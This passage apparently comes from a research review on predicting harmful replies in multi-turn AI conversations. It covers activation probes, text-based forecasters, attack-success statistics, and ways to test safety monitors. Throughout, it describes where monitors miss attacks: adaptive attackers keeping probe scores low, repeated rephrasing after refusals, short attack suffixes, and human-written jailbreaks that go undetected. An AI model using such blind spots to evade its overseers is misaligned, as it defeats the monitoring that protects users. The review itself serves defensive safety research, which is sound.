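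The evidence on missed attacks comes from a test in which Anthropic invited people to break the system and offered bounties for success. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. An attacker who can adapt to a probe may find inputs that keep the probe's score low, so results on a fixed set of attacks can overstate the protection it gives.

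Cunningham and colleagues label the whole exchange, including the reply. This label reflects the model's behavior more closely than a label for the user's request would, but the probe still isn't a forecaster, because it keeps running while the model writes and its training deliberately discourages early predictions of harm. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one later becomes harmful, a calibrated forecast during the shared opening would give a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues want the probe to classify the opening as harmless, because a false alarm would cut off a legitimate reply.

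They achieve this by giving the tokens in an exchange unequal weight in training. If z_t is the probe's score at token t, smoothed over 16 tokens and before conversion to a probability, the weight of that token's error is

w_t = e^{z_t} / (e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + … + e^{z_T})

where T is the number of tokens. A token with a score of −4 has about 1/400 of the weight of one with a score of 2. The probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for scoring the opening as harmless, even if the exchange ends badly. A low score from such a probe before the reply is not evidence that the reply will be safe.

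Some jailbreak labels depend on what the model did, not only on what the user asked for. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) trains a text-reading detector on 98,626 conversations and counts a conversation as a jailbreak only if an assistant turn contains harmful content that the user obtained by manipulation. Such labels could also be used to train a pre-generation probe, provided that the probed model wrote the replies.

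Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, go further by labeling the parts of each conversation separately. A judge model splits the conversation into chunks, such as a request, an action or an explanation, and labels each one as harmful or not. If the user asks for help with an attack and the model refuses, the request counts as harmful but the refusal doesn't. Their probe, built for Reflection AI's model Beam, updates a running summary of the activations at every token, so its score can reflect earlier messages.

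On held-out conversations, this probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, while the language model Kimi K3, which read the text, detected 72.7%. Alfano and colleagues set both the probe and Kimi K3 to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless conversations. When a chunk comes from the model's side of the conversation, its label describes a model's behavior, but not always Beam's, because other models produced some of the conversations and Beam only read them.

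The probe also reads the chunk it scores. It can give some advance warning within a chunk, since the model's reasoning and the harmful action that follows often share one label. Researchers could test it as a forecast by comparing its score at the last token before a reply with the labels for that reply, using only conversations in which Beam wrote the replies.

Alfano and colleagues instead replayed attacks adapted to Beam, and counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response. The estimated attack success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. Under this rule, a flag at the last token of a harmful reply still counts as a block. A flag that late is early enough if the system holds back each reply until it is complete, but too late if it shows the text as the model writes it.

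## How forecasts weaken with the number of turns ahead

A warning five turns before a harmful reply would leave plenty of time to act, but the conversation can also change unpredictably in those five turns.

### What happens between the reading and the behavior

Between a reading at turn t and the reply at turn t + k, the user writes k new messages and the model writes k other replies, any of which can make the forecast wrong.

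A model's next reply seems to depend heavily on the latest user message, as its position on the Assistant Axis did, and user messages are hard to predict. *OnePred* (2026) compares systems that predict a user's next message, using a judge model to score the predictions. A system that used the whole conversation so far scored 45.3 in conversations of two to five turns and 41.7 in those of ten or more, so extra history did not make users easier to predict.

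The model's replies also become part of the context, so chance in sampling one reply can affect everything after it. *EmoTrace* (2026) measures how long mistakes last in emotional-support conversations, where a system has to choose a strategy at each turn. The accuracy of two baseline systems fell steadily from turn 1 to turn 8 as earlier errors affected later turns. After choosing a wrong strategy, the two systems needed 2.9 and 3.4 turns to recover.

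An attacker can respond to each refusal, which weakens early forecasts further. Suppose the model starts with a 20% chance of complying with each attempt in one conversation and a 60% chance in another. If the attacker can make ten attempts, rephrasing the request each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 89% in the first conversation and almost 100% in the second. Even a perfect reading of the initial difference would then do little to predict which attack succeeds.

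Pressure may also make the next reply harder to predict when the message is known in advance. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 4B math questions and then repeatedly sent the same follow-up. They trained linear probes on last-token activations to predict whether the model would change its answer at the next request. With equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers, so that chance was 0.5, the probes scored about 0.89 when the follow-up was "Think again" but only 0.51 to 0.58 when it was "You are wrong". Neither new content nor sampling explains the gap, because the follow-up never varied and the models answered at temperature 0. The 0.89 could partly reflect the turn number, if most changes came after the first few requests.

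### A simple model of decay

The following model is only an illustration. Let z(t) be some property of the model's state at turn t, such as a projection onto a direction, scaled so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across conversations. At each turn, part of it carries over and the rest is new:

z(t+1) = ρz(t) + noise

The noise represents new messages and random sampling. If it is independent of the current state and has variance 1 − ρ², the total variance stays at 1 and the correlation between successive turns is ρ. Each additional turn multiplies the correlation by ρ, so the correlation k turns ahead is ρ^k.

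Now suppose that part of the state never changes during a conversation. If this part accounts for a share s of the variance, the correlation at horizon k is

s + (1 − s)ρ^k

| Turns ahead | Passing state, ρ = 0.7 | 30% stable, rest ρ = 0.7 | Passing state, ρ = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
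| 20 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

The correlation falls by the same proportion at every turn and approaches zero if the activations reflect a passing state, but levels off above zero if they reflect a lasting disposition. Telling these apart requires measuring the correlation many turns ahead. The last two columns have the same correlation at five turns and differ by only 0.05 at three turns, where the standard error with 400 conversations would be about 0.035. At 20 turns they differ by 0.27, which is easy to detect.

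A probe measures the state imperfectly, so the shape of the curve matters more than its height. If the probe's score has a correlation of 0.8 with z and its errors are independent, every entry in the table shrinks by a fifth. If a direction's meaning changes during the conversation, late readings will be inaccurate at any horizon. The model also leaves out attackers, whose messages depend on the state and so are not independent noise.

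He et al. fitted a similar Markov chain to real answers, in which a language model is either right or wrong at each turn, switching from right to wrong with probability p and from wrong to right with probability q. The correlation between correctness at two turns k apart is then (1 − p − q)^k, and accuracy settles at q/(p + q). For GPT-4.1-nano under repeated "Think again" prompts, the simulated accuracy at turn 10 was within 0.4 percentage points of the real accuracy. But a good fit to average accuracy doesn't show that individual questions follow the chain. Some may be consistently easy and others consistently hard, in which case early answers would predict later ones better than the chain implies.

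Other measurements suggest that persistence varies a lot. In *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), personas disclosed more about themselves at turn 7, then disclosed little for the next four turns. At turn 11, the effect on the model's behavior was still 78% of its original size in Qwen3-32B and 38% in Phi-4. If the effect shrank by the same proportion each turn, ρ would be about 0.94 for Qwen3-32B and 0.79 for Phi-4. The experiment could not show whether the disclosure itself or recent history in general caused the lasting effect.

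Traces in activations can fade much faster. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) measures how much a stated plan changes an agent's activations as the agent carries out household tasks in a text game. The effect shrank by a factor of 4.1 between the first and second actions after the plan. The agent may still have the plan, because it can attend to the earlier text, so a probe on the current token may miss something that still affects behavior.

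### A lasting signal can come from the task

A model has the same weights in every conversation, so its general willingness to comply raises the base rate but can't explain why one conversation differs from another. Any accuracy that doesn't fall with the number of turns ahead has to come from something that stays fixed within a conversation but differs between conversations, such as the system prompt, the topic or the user's aim. A probe's accuracy could therefore barely fall with distance because the probe detects the topic.

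In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether an agent would eventually fail at a crafting game or an online shopping task. The probes read activations at the last token of the agent's action in each of the first six rounds of episodes that lasted up to 20 rounds. Stopping the runs that the probes flagged saved up to 60% of generated tokens while keeping about 90% of the runs that would have succeeded. However, the evaluation pooled tasks of different difficulty, so the result may partly reflect the probes' ability to identify harder tasks rather than to forecast behavior many turns ahead.

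In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) used repeated attempts at the same task to separate the two. Two open models had each tried 500 coding tasks ten times. The researchers read activations at the end of the agent's own output after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10, and trained linear probes to predict the final result. When they compared successful runs only with failed runs of the same task, the average AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2. They had enough data on Laguna to rule out an AUROC above about 0.55.

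A pooled score barely shows this weakening, because more than 99.9% of its pairs compare runs of different tasks. In another collection of coding runs, a predictor that used only each task's failure rate had a pooled AUROC of 0.945, although it could do no better than 0.5 within a task. It would forecast equally well any number of turns ahead without using anything from the run itself.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did find a signal specific to the run when they took the reading later. A predictor using features of the agents' visible behavior had a within-task AUROC of 0.509 after one turn and 0.598 after ten, measured on the same runs. Failures were also more predictable in weaker models. Ruan and colleagues used models with at most 7 billion parameters, so some of their signal may be specific to the run. Their data include four or eight attempts at each task, which would be enough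 to check this.

### Recast, a forecaster that sees only text

The clearest measurements of forecasts at different horizons during attacks come from a system that doesn't use activations. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents Recast, a forecaster that reads the conversation after each reply and estimates when the first safety violation will occur.

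A separate text model turns each exchange into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Recast then searches for relevant evidence in the most recent exchanges and in memory slots that summarize the older ones. It combines this evidence into a description of the current risk, compares that with the previous turn's description, and passes the sequence of descriptions and changes to a small transformer. The transformer outputs the probability that a violation will occur in exactly one turn, in exactly two turns, and so on up to a limit H, plus the probability that it will occur later or never. The risk score is the total probability of a violation within H turns. For example, with H = 3 and probabilities of 10%, 30% and 20% for the next three turns, the score is 0.6, which would trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0.5.

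Lin and colleagues trained Recast on 10,000 conversations, half of them harmful. The harmless half included conversations made by rewriting the dangerous turns of attacks for a safety-related purpose. The table shows how the forecasts changed with H. Negative log-likelihood is a penalty that grows as the forecaster gives less probability to what happened, and the expected error is the average gap, in turns, between the forecast and actual times.

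| H | Negative log-likelihood | Expected error (turns) | Typical probability given to the actual outcome | Penalty for guessing evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 84% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 64% | 1.39 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 53% | 1.79 |

The last two columns follow from the definition of the penalty. The penalty rises partly because Recast chooses between two outcomes when H = 1 and among six when H = 5. Relative to the penalty for guessing evenly, Recast's penalty rises only from 26% to 36%. The expected error can also be larger when the forecast covers more turns. H is the length of a window, so the results for H = 5 include violations one to five turns away and don't show how accurate Recast is at exactly five turns.

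Comparing scores at fixed distances from the violation comes closer to giving a decay curve. On average, harmful conversations scored 0.15 higher than matched harmless ones at the farthest of four distances, and the gap grew to 0.41, 0.56 and then 0.69 as the violation approached. However, the scores only forecast violations within a limited window, so a low score is correct when the violation lies beyond it.

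With H = 3, Recast flagged 88.3% of violations in advance, by an average of 2.41 turns, with a false-alarm rate of 12.3%. It caught 94.3% of privacy violations with a false-alarm rate of 24.6%, but only 77.1% of chemical and biological violations, with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%.

Some early warnings probably did not forecast timing accurately. When Lin and colleagues lowered the alarm threshold to 0.3, the average lead rose to 3.32 turns, so at least some alarms came before the violation was within the three-turn window. Recast may have detected the kind of conversation that usually ends in a violation without predicting when the violation would happen. Because its training set contrasts attacks with harmless conversations, it is also unclear how well it would distinguish successful attacks from ones the model resists.

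Forecasts were better in longer conversations. The negative log-likelihood fell from 0.63 in conversations of up to three turns to 0.29 in those of eight or more, and the share of violations with an early warning rose from 79.4% to 93.2%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the additional context. Another possible reason is that most turns of a long attack are far from the violation, so "not within three turns" is often correct and probably easy to predict. False alarms also rose, from 5.3% to 19.3%, possibly because each extra turn gave Recast another chance to raise one.

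Using Recast's warnings to trigger a defense reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 71.5% to 45.9%. Recast was not trained on two of the four. A defense that uses the conversation's history without forecasting did about as well, at 45.7%. The target models answered at temperature 0, which removed random sampling, one of the reasons forecasts weaken over more turns. Forecasts could therefore be worse for models that sample their replies.

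### No such curve for pre-generation probes

A literature search in December 2026 found no equivalent curve for probes that read activations before generation. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) reviews work on probing and notes that the probes all predict properties of the current run.

The closest measurement uses stories instead of conversations. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) trains probes to predict later events in a story from activations at the end of earlier events, and reports results for each combination of position in the story and distance ahead. Across four models, the probes did better in 58 of 650 combinations than a baseline that used only how common each event was, after correction for the number of tests. Some combinations had few stories, so noise may explain some of the failures to beat the baseline.

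In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) learned a version of the equation for z from real data. They compressed a model's activations into 128 numbers and trained a second network to predict the next values of those numbers. But each step in their equation is one token, not one turn. A correlation of 0.99 from one token to the next would fall below 0.01 after 500 tokens if it decayed as in the simple model, so high predictability per token can disappear within a single reply. They used the compressed state from the first 5% to 10% of a reply to predict whether the model would give in to a user's pressure in that same reply.

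### How much of an attack's history matters

A reading early in an attack is useful for predicting the outcome only if the outcome still depends on the early turns, or if those turns give away what the attacker will do next. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested the dependence directly. They took an attack, kept only its last k messages, and sent them unchanged in a new conversation where the target model wrote new replies. If v is the original attack's score and v_k is the score with only the last k messages, the effective horizon is

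the smallest k for which v_k ≥ v − ε

where ε is a small tolerance. Suppose a five-message attack scores 5. If its last message alone scores 2, the last two score 4 and the last three score 5, then with no tolerance the effective horizon is three messages, or 60% of the attack.

They measured this for successful attacks of at most five turns from two automated methods, X-Teaming and TROJail. For attacks of three or more turns, the effective horizon averaged 50% to 60% of the original length. In a larger set of 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming, it averaged 51%, or about two and a half messages. For two-turn attacks, it averaged 73% for X-Teaming and 68% for TROJail. A two-turn attack can only have a value of 50% or 100%, so the last message was enough by itself in 54% of X-Teaming's two-turn attacks and 64% of TROJail's.

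These figures suggest that the result of a five-turn attack often doesn't depend on the model's state during the first two turns. If the last three messages succeed in a new conversation, they work without any earlier change in that state. A probe that correctly detected growing compliance at turn 2 would then add little to a forecast for turn 5.

An early reading could still help if it revealed what the attacker was going to ask. Removing Recast's long-term memory reduced the share of violations with an early warning from 88.3% to 80.8%, which is consistent with this possibility. Older turns can be evidence of an attacker's aim even when the attack would work without them. Wei and colleagues also point out that the attacker may have needed the early turns to find the later messages.

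The method may somewhat underestimate how much history matters. It tries several lengths and keeps the shortest that works, so if the target model samples its replies, an attack gets several chances to succeed by luck. Even when a replay succeeds, the early turns may still have affected the odds of success. Testing this would require sending the same final messages after many different openings and comparing success rates.

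### Drift that levels off

Forecasts can weaken for turns further ahead even if the model's average behavior stops changing. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured drift as the difference between a model's token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1 given the same conversation. In one task, the model had to keep rewriting a passage in a formal style while the user pushed for a more casual one. The difference fluctuated over eight turns but did not keep growing. The difference also stayed within a fairly narrow range in a second task, where the models played customers of a shop or an airline.

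They fitted a line to the change in drift from each turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + bD(t) + noise

When b is negative, high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise, with an equilibrium at −a/b. For Llama-3.1-70B in the rewriting task, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05, so the equilibrium was about 14.8.

Independent noise around a fixed average, without a restoring force, would also produce the negative b that Dongre and colleagues interpret as a restoring force. Moving D(t) to the other side of the equation shows that ρ is 1 + b, which is −0.05 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.04 for GPT-4.1, and such noise would give values this close to zero. The estimates are also unstable in such short conversations. For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders of the original instructions, b was −2.44, which would make ρ −1.44 and cause deviations to grow at every turn.

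The result is therefore good evidence against unlimited drift in these tasks, but it also suggests that early readings will predict later drift poorly. If every conversation fluctuates around the same level with ρ near zero, the average drift across conversations at turn 8 is easy to forecast, but a conversation's drift at one turn contains almost no information about its drift at the next. Early readings would help predict drift many turns ahead only if different conversations settled at different levels.

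*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes something similar for whole styles of discussion. Pairs of models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, and a separate text model turned each reply into a vector. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies moved toward a region typical of that model. Runs with different random seeds ended in similar places. The regions also formed when the models had no assigned side.

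To measure how distinct these regions were, the experimenters divided the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the first model's replies. The scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and the experimenters counted any score above 1 as separation. That standard is too easy to meet, because two models whose final replies had the same average and spread would each score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2, so their regions may overlap considerably.

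An attractor makes late behavior easier to predict from the model's identity, which an operator already knows. It can also make early readings less useful, because conversations that start differently end up more alike. Early readings would help more if a model had several attractors and the early turns determined which one it approached.

The other participant also affects where a conversation ends. When two different models debated, each usually finished between the region it reaches with a copy of itself and the region its partner reaches with its own copy. On a scale from 0 (the model's own region) to 1 (its partner's), Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67. Forecasting GPT-4.1 nano's last reply from its first would therefore require knowing which model it was talking to.

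## How to check a forecast against transcripts

Most of the methods needed to test a pre-generation probe several turns ahead already exist. They come from studies that forecast other things, such as emotions in dialogue, quarrels on internet forums, and how often a new model will misbehave. For a probe that warns of harmful replies, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose the probe, layer, token, alarm threshold, target behavior and scoring rule, and record them before looking at any test outcome.
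2. Give the model each conversation up to a user message, and save the probe's score before the model replies.
3. Let the same model continue from that point several times, for as many turns as the forecast covers.
4. Have a judge model label every reply without access to the scores, and have people check the labels.
5. Score the forecasts separately for each number of turns ahead.
6. Keep all turns and continuations of a conversation on the same side of the split between training and test data, and include test conversations from a source that the training data lacks.
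7. Run simpler forecasters on the same cases.

### Recording forecasts and outcomes

Researchers are less likely to notice a mistake that favors their own method, which is one reason to record everything in advance. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, registered forecasts of how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, along with the simpler forecasts they hoped to beat. They later found a copying error in one of the simpler forecasts, which gave 74 incidents per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Correcting it changed their method's average score from slightly better than that of the simpler forecasts to slightly worse.

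Information about the outcome can also leak into a score. A token at the end of a sentence may include the first characters of the next one, so *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* discards readings from tokens that contain later text. In *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) wrote 56 automated tests to check that their forecasts used nothing from future turns.

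The continuations have to come from the model whose activations the probe read. Researchers need several from each starting point to estimate how much of the outcome is chance, but adding conversations may help more than adding continuations of each one. When He and Jiralerspong trained their metamodels, eight answers per prompt gave most of the benefit of sixteen, and adding prompts helped more.

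Testing a forecast beyond the next reply also requires user messages. A fixed script keeps them the same in every continuation, so any differences in outcome come from the model. A simulated user can react to each reply, as an attacker would. A probe might predict the model's behavior well with scripted messages but badly with a simulated user, or the reverse.

Judge errors matter most for rare behaviors. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful, and a judge model catches 95% of harmful replies but wrongly labels 1% of harmless ones as harmful. Among 100,000 replies, it would label 95 harmful replies and 999 harmless ones as harmful. Fewer than one in ten of its positive labels would be right, and a forecaster that identified every harmful reply without error would have an AUROC of only about 0.54 when measured against these labels. People therefore need to check most of the positive labels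 and a random sample of the negative ones. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, a majority of three people accepted 91.9% of the story events that a language model had marked. That may be accurate enough for common events, but not for a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 replies.

The further ahead a forecast looks, the fewer conversations are long enough to check it. A conversation that ends at turn 8 can't show whether a forecast for turn 10 was right, so it has to be left out of that calculation, not counted as harmless. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* applies this rule to stories, and only 5 to 12 stories per model remained at the greatest distances. The remaining cases are also the longest, so accuracy may change with distance partly because the cases differ. Comparing all distances on the same set of long conversations avoids this problem, though the results may not apply to short ones.

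Testing a forecast on conversations from a new source checks the threshold as well as the probe. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), a threshold set on one dataset flagged all 120 harmless conversations from another.

### What a probe has to beat

The base rate is the easiest baseline to beat. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, probes predicted the types of events in a story better than the base rate did for at least four events ahead, in all four models. But they beat both main text-only predictors only for the next event. Comparing the probes only with the base rate would therefore make the activations' advantage seem to extend at least four events ahead instead of one.

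A forecast based on behavior so far can be much harder to beat. Wen and colleagues tested one on recorded dialogues in which people had rated each speaker's emotions at every turn. Their persistence baseline predicts that speakers will feel as they did when they last spoke. Its predictions had a concordance correlation of 0.63 with the actual ratings one turn ahead and 0.55 three turns ahead, where 1 means an exact match. The best neural network that predicted the ratings directly reached 0.14.

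The comparison was uneven because the persistence baseline had the earlier ratings and the network didn't. When Wen and colleagues built the earlier rating into a network's prediction, the network scored 0.629 against 0.625 for persistence, so it had learned almost nothing beyond what persistence already captured. When they replaced the earlier ratings with a model's estimates, persistence fell to 0.07.

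For a language model, the same rule predicts a harmful reply whenever the judge labeled the previous reply harmful. It would be right on most turns if behavior rarely changed, but it could never predict the first harmful reply. A probe therefore needs a separate score on conversations that have been harmless so far. Wen and colleagues similarly switched to predicting whether a speaker's emotion would change. On that task, trained forecasters beat chance on three of four datasets, with AUROCs of up to 0.72 on one and 0.56 on another.

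The latest user message may contain everything that the probe detects, as the controls for prompt content showed. This can be tested by comparing the probe with a text classifier that reads only that message, with thresholds set so that both have the same false alarm rate. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) makes this comparison for a probe that flags the calls in which an AI agent leaks information, and the classifier caught fewer leaks than the probe.

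A stronger text-only baseline uses the whole conversation. Prompting a capable language model for a prediction is an easy way to build one, but the resulting baseline can be too weak. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* compares prompted models with a trained one, called a Behavior Forecaster, which starts as a copy of the model under study. Given one finished answer, including the reasoning, it predicts how likely the original model is to give the same answer again. The labels come from running the original model ten times on each prompt. For Qwen3.5-2B, the trained forecaster's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the observed rates, compared with 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.22 for GPT-5.4 given the same text. A probe could therefore beat both prompted models without adding anything to what a trained model can predict from the text.

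The table shows how the result depended on the forecaster's input and training for another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think.

| Input | Training | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, reasoning and answer | All weights, starting from OLMo's | 0.57 |
| Prompt, reasoning and answer | All weights, starting from random values | 0.48 |
| Prompt, reasoning and answer | Only a small network on top of OLMo's activations | 0.48 |
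| Prompt only | All weights, starting from OLMo's | 0.35 |

Training a small network on unchanged activations is a form of probing. That network did no better in rank correlation than one trained from scratch on the text, although it did slightly better in ordinary correlation (0.55 against 0.50). The last row is the closest to a pre-generation forecast, because that forecaster was given neither the reasoning nor the answer.

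The text baseline's training data also needs to resemble the test data as closely as the probe's does. The Behavior Forecaster's rank correlations were only 0.24, 0.12 and 0.01 on datasets it hadn't been trained on, and rose only after further training on them.

### Warning now or waiting

A forecaster with accurate probabilities still needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. Most systems raise one as soon as the probability exceeds a threshold, which ignores the chance that the danger will pass. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, studied this choice in arguments on Change My View, a Reddit forum. After each comment, a forecaster has to decide whether to warn that the discussion will end in a personal attack. An alarm counts as a success if an attack follows at any later point and as a false alarm if the discussion stays civil.

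When the probability passes the threshold, their system has a language model write ten possible next comments, and the forecaster estimates the probability again after each one. If more than seven of the comments bring the probability back below the threshold, the system waits for the real comment.

This reduced the share of civil discussions with a false alarm from 34.3% to 26.7%, but it also reduced the share of attacks caught from 76.1% to 68.4%. Accuracy stayed at 70.9%. Raising the original forecaster's threshold has the same two effects, so comparing against that is fairer. With a threshold chosen on the test data to give the same rate of false alarms, the original forecaster caught 66.8% of attacks, so the simulated comments improved detection by only 1.6 percentage points.

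People seem better than the model at judging when to wait. Kim and colleagues had nine volunteers play the task as a game. In the second round, the volunteers gave false alarms in 15.6% of civil discussions, compared with 36.2% for the model on the same sample, at similar accuracy. The model's estimated probability fell right after 61% of its own alarms but after only 24% of the volunteers' alarms.

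A monitor for a language model could simulate the next turns in the same way. Simulating only the next reply would have little point, since the system could generate that reply and check it before the user sees it. Waiting is also riskier when a single reply can do serious harm.

Early alarms leave more time to act, but ordinary recall treats them the same as late ones. Wen and colleagues weight each correct alarm by how many turns ahead it comes:

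w = min(turns ahead / 3, 1)

R = (sum of w over correct alarms) / (number of events to predict)

The score 2PR/(P + R) combines R with the precision P, the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose ten conversations each contain a harmful reply, and a forecaster raises ten alarms, of which six are correct. Two of the correct alarms come one turn ahead, two come two turns ahead, and two come at least three turns ahead, so they get weights of 1/3, 2/3 and 1 respectively. Then P is 0.6 and R is (2/3 + 4/3 + 2)/10 = 0.4, which gives a score of 0.48. Without the weights, the score would be 0.6.

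The choice of a three-turn limit can affect how methods rank. On one dataset, reducing the limit to two turns removed one alarm policy's advantage over another. Researchers should therefore set both the limit and the threshold in advance.

### False alarms across conversations and turns

Kulkarni's best classifier on mixed data detected 89.4% of attacks with 2.4% false positives, and more than half of the test conversations were attacks. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, the share of flagged conversations that really were harmful would be

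(0.001 × 0.894) / (0.001 × 0.894 + 0.999 × 0.024) ≈ 0.036

or about 3.6%. In 100,000 conversations, the classifier would flag 89 of the 100 harmful ones and about 2,400 harmless ones. For half of its flags to be correct at the same detection rate, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

Repeated testing adds more false alarms. If a probe has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each turn and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one in 15 turns is

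1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.14

or about 14%. Keeping the rate at 1% for the whole conversation would require a rate of about 0.07% per turn.

Turns are rarely independent, because whatever raises a harmless conversation's score at one turn is often still there at the next. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, a false-alarm rate of 5% per call would have flagged about 69% of episodes if the flags were independent. It actually flagged 59%. The probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls, but only 24% of the calls it flagged were leaks.

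Setting the threshold on whole conversations accounts for this clustering. An operator can record the highest score in each of many harmless conversations and choose the threshold that only 1% of those scores exceed. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) also uses harmless runs to set its threshold, keeping false alarms within a fixed limit, and allows at most one alarm per run.

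Confirming a low false-alarm rate takes many conversations. If n harmless conversations produce no alarms, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), a formula that *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies to its own tests. The limit is 22% for 12 conversations and about 1% for 300.

### Guarantees from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labeled examples to choose a threshold with a guaranteed success rate, whatever the distribution of the scores. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) applies it to multi-turn attacks. The system computes a risk score at every turn and ends the conversation when the score crosses the threshold. One version decides before the model replies and aims to stop each attack no later than the first malicious message.

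To set the threshold, they need a calibration set of attacks in which someone has marked that message. If high scores mean danger, each attack reduces to one number:

m = the highest score up to and including the first malicious message

The system stops an attack in time if m reaches the threshold. Suppose there are 19 calibration attacks and the target is to stop 90% of attacks. The method sets the threshold at the second-lowest m, so the system would have stopped 18 of the 19 in time. If a new attack of the same kind is added to the 19, its m is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The system misses the new attack only if its m is the lowest or second lowest, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%.

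The threshold has to stop at least γ(n + 1) of the n calibration attacks, where γ is the target. Fifteen attacks can support a target of at most 15/16, or about 94%, and a 99% target requires at least 99 attacks. If there are too few attacks for the target, the guarantee holds only if every conversation is stopped at the start. Because m is a maximum over turns, the guarantee covers the whole conversation and needs no correction for repeated testing.

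The argument assumes the conversations are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability would be the same in any order. The turns of one conversation are not exchangeable, because the attacker's fifth message responds to the model's fourth reply. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each conversation as a single unit.

The assumption can still fail when replies in deployment differ from those in the calibration set. If an update makes the model refuse at turn 2, attackers will write different messages at turn 3, and m will have a different distribution. The distribution can also change if the system responds to an alarm by adding a warning instead of ending the conversation, since the calibration attacks contain no such warnings. And if an attacker learns from a blocked conversation and then starts another, the second depends on the first.

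Zhang and colleagues tested one such change by calibrating on some attack strategies and testing on others. The system met its target in most cases but not all. When calibration and testing used the same strategies, the team found no violations beyond chance in 78 combinations of dataset, classifier and setting, and the guarantee held with as few as 15 calibration attacks.

However, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 19 attacks and a 90% target, a threshold's true success rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. An operator with one small calibration set could therefore get a rate well below 90%.

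The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. Zhang and colleagues had the system decide before each reply whether to stop the conversation, and let it stop 5% of harmless conversations. It missed the first malicious message in 2% to 12% of attacks written by language models and in 58% to 62% of attacks written by people, which came from the MHJ set. Guaranteeing 90% detection of the human-written attacks would mean stopping many more harmless conversations.

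Their scores come from text, and in the version that decides before the reply, the labels mark malicious messages rather than harmful replies. The same proof would work for a pre-generation probe if m were the highest score up to the turn of the first harmful reply and the calibration set contained only conversations with a harmful reply. The probe also could not be trained on the calibration conversations.

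A system can also meet a guarantee by making few predictions. Wen and colleagues used a related method to limit the average error per dialogue, counting a dialogue without predictions as having no errors. The average met the target in all 12 configurations they tested. But with a target of 10% on one dataset, one forecaster made only about 2% of the possible predictions. Its average error was 7.7% over all dialogues and 57% over those where it made any prediction.

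### Conversations that end early or change course

A conversation may end before the predicted behavior has had time to occur. Statisticians call such a case censored. The invented example below follows 100 conversations for three turns.

| Turn | Still running | First harmful reply | Ended without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 6 | 24 |
| 3 | 30 | 3 | 27 |

The model gave a harmful reply in 19 of the 100 conversations, but some ended before the third turn. At each turn, the model gave a harmful reply in 10% of the conversations still running. If all 100 had lasted three turns, about 27% (1 − 0.9³) would have included a harmful reply.

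The rate among conversations still running is the hazard. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses it to study when a model under pressure first gives a wrong answer, in conversations of up to eight rounds. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) also estimates how experimental conditions change the hazard. The same kind of model can test a probe's score s:

log(h_t / (1 − h_t)) = α_t + βs

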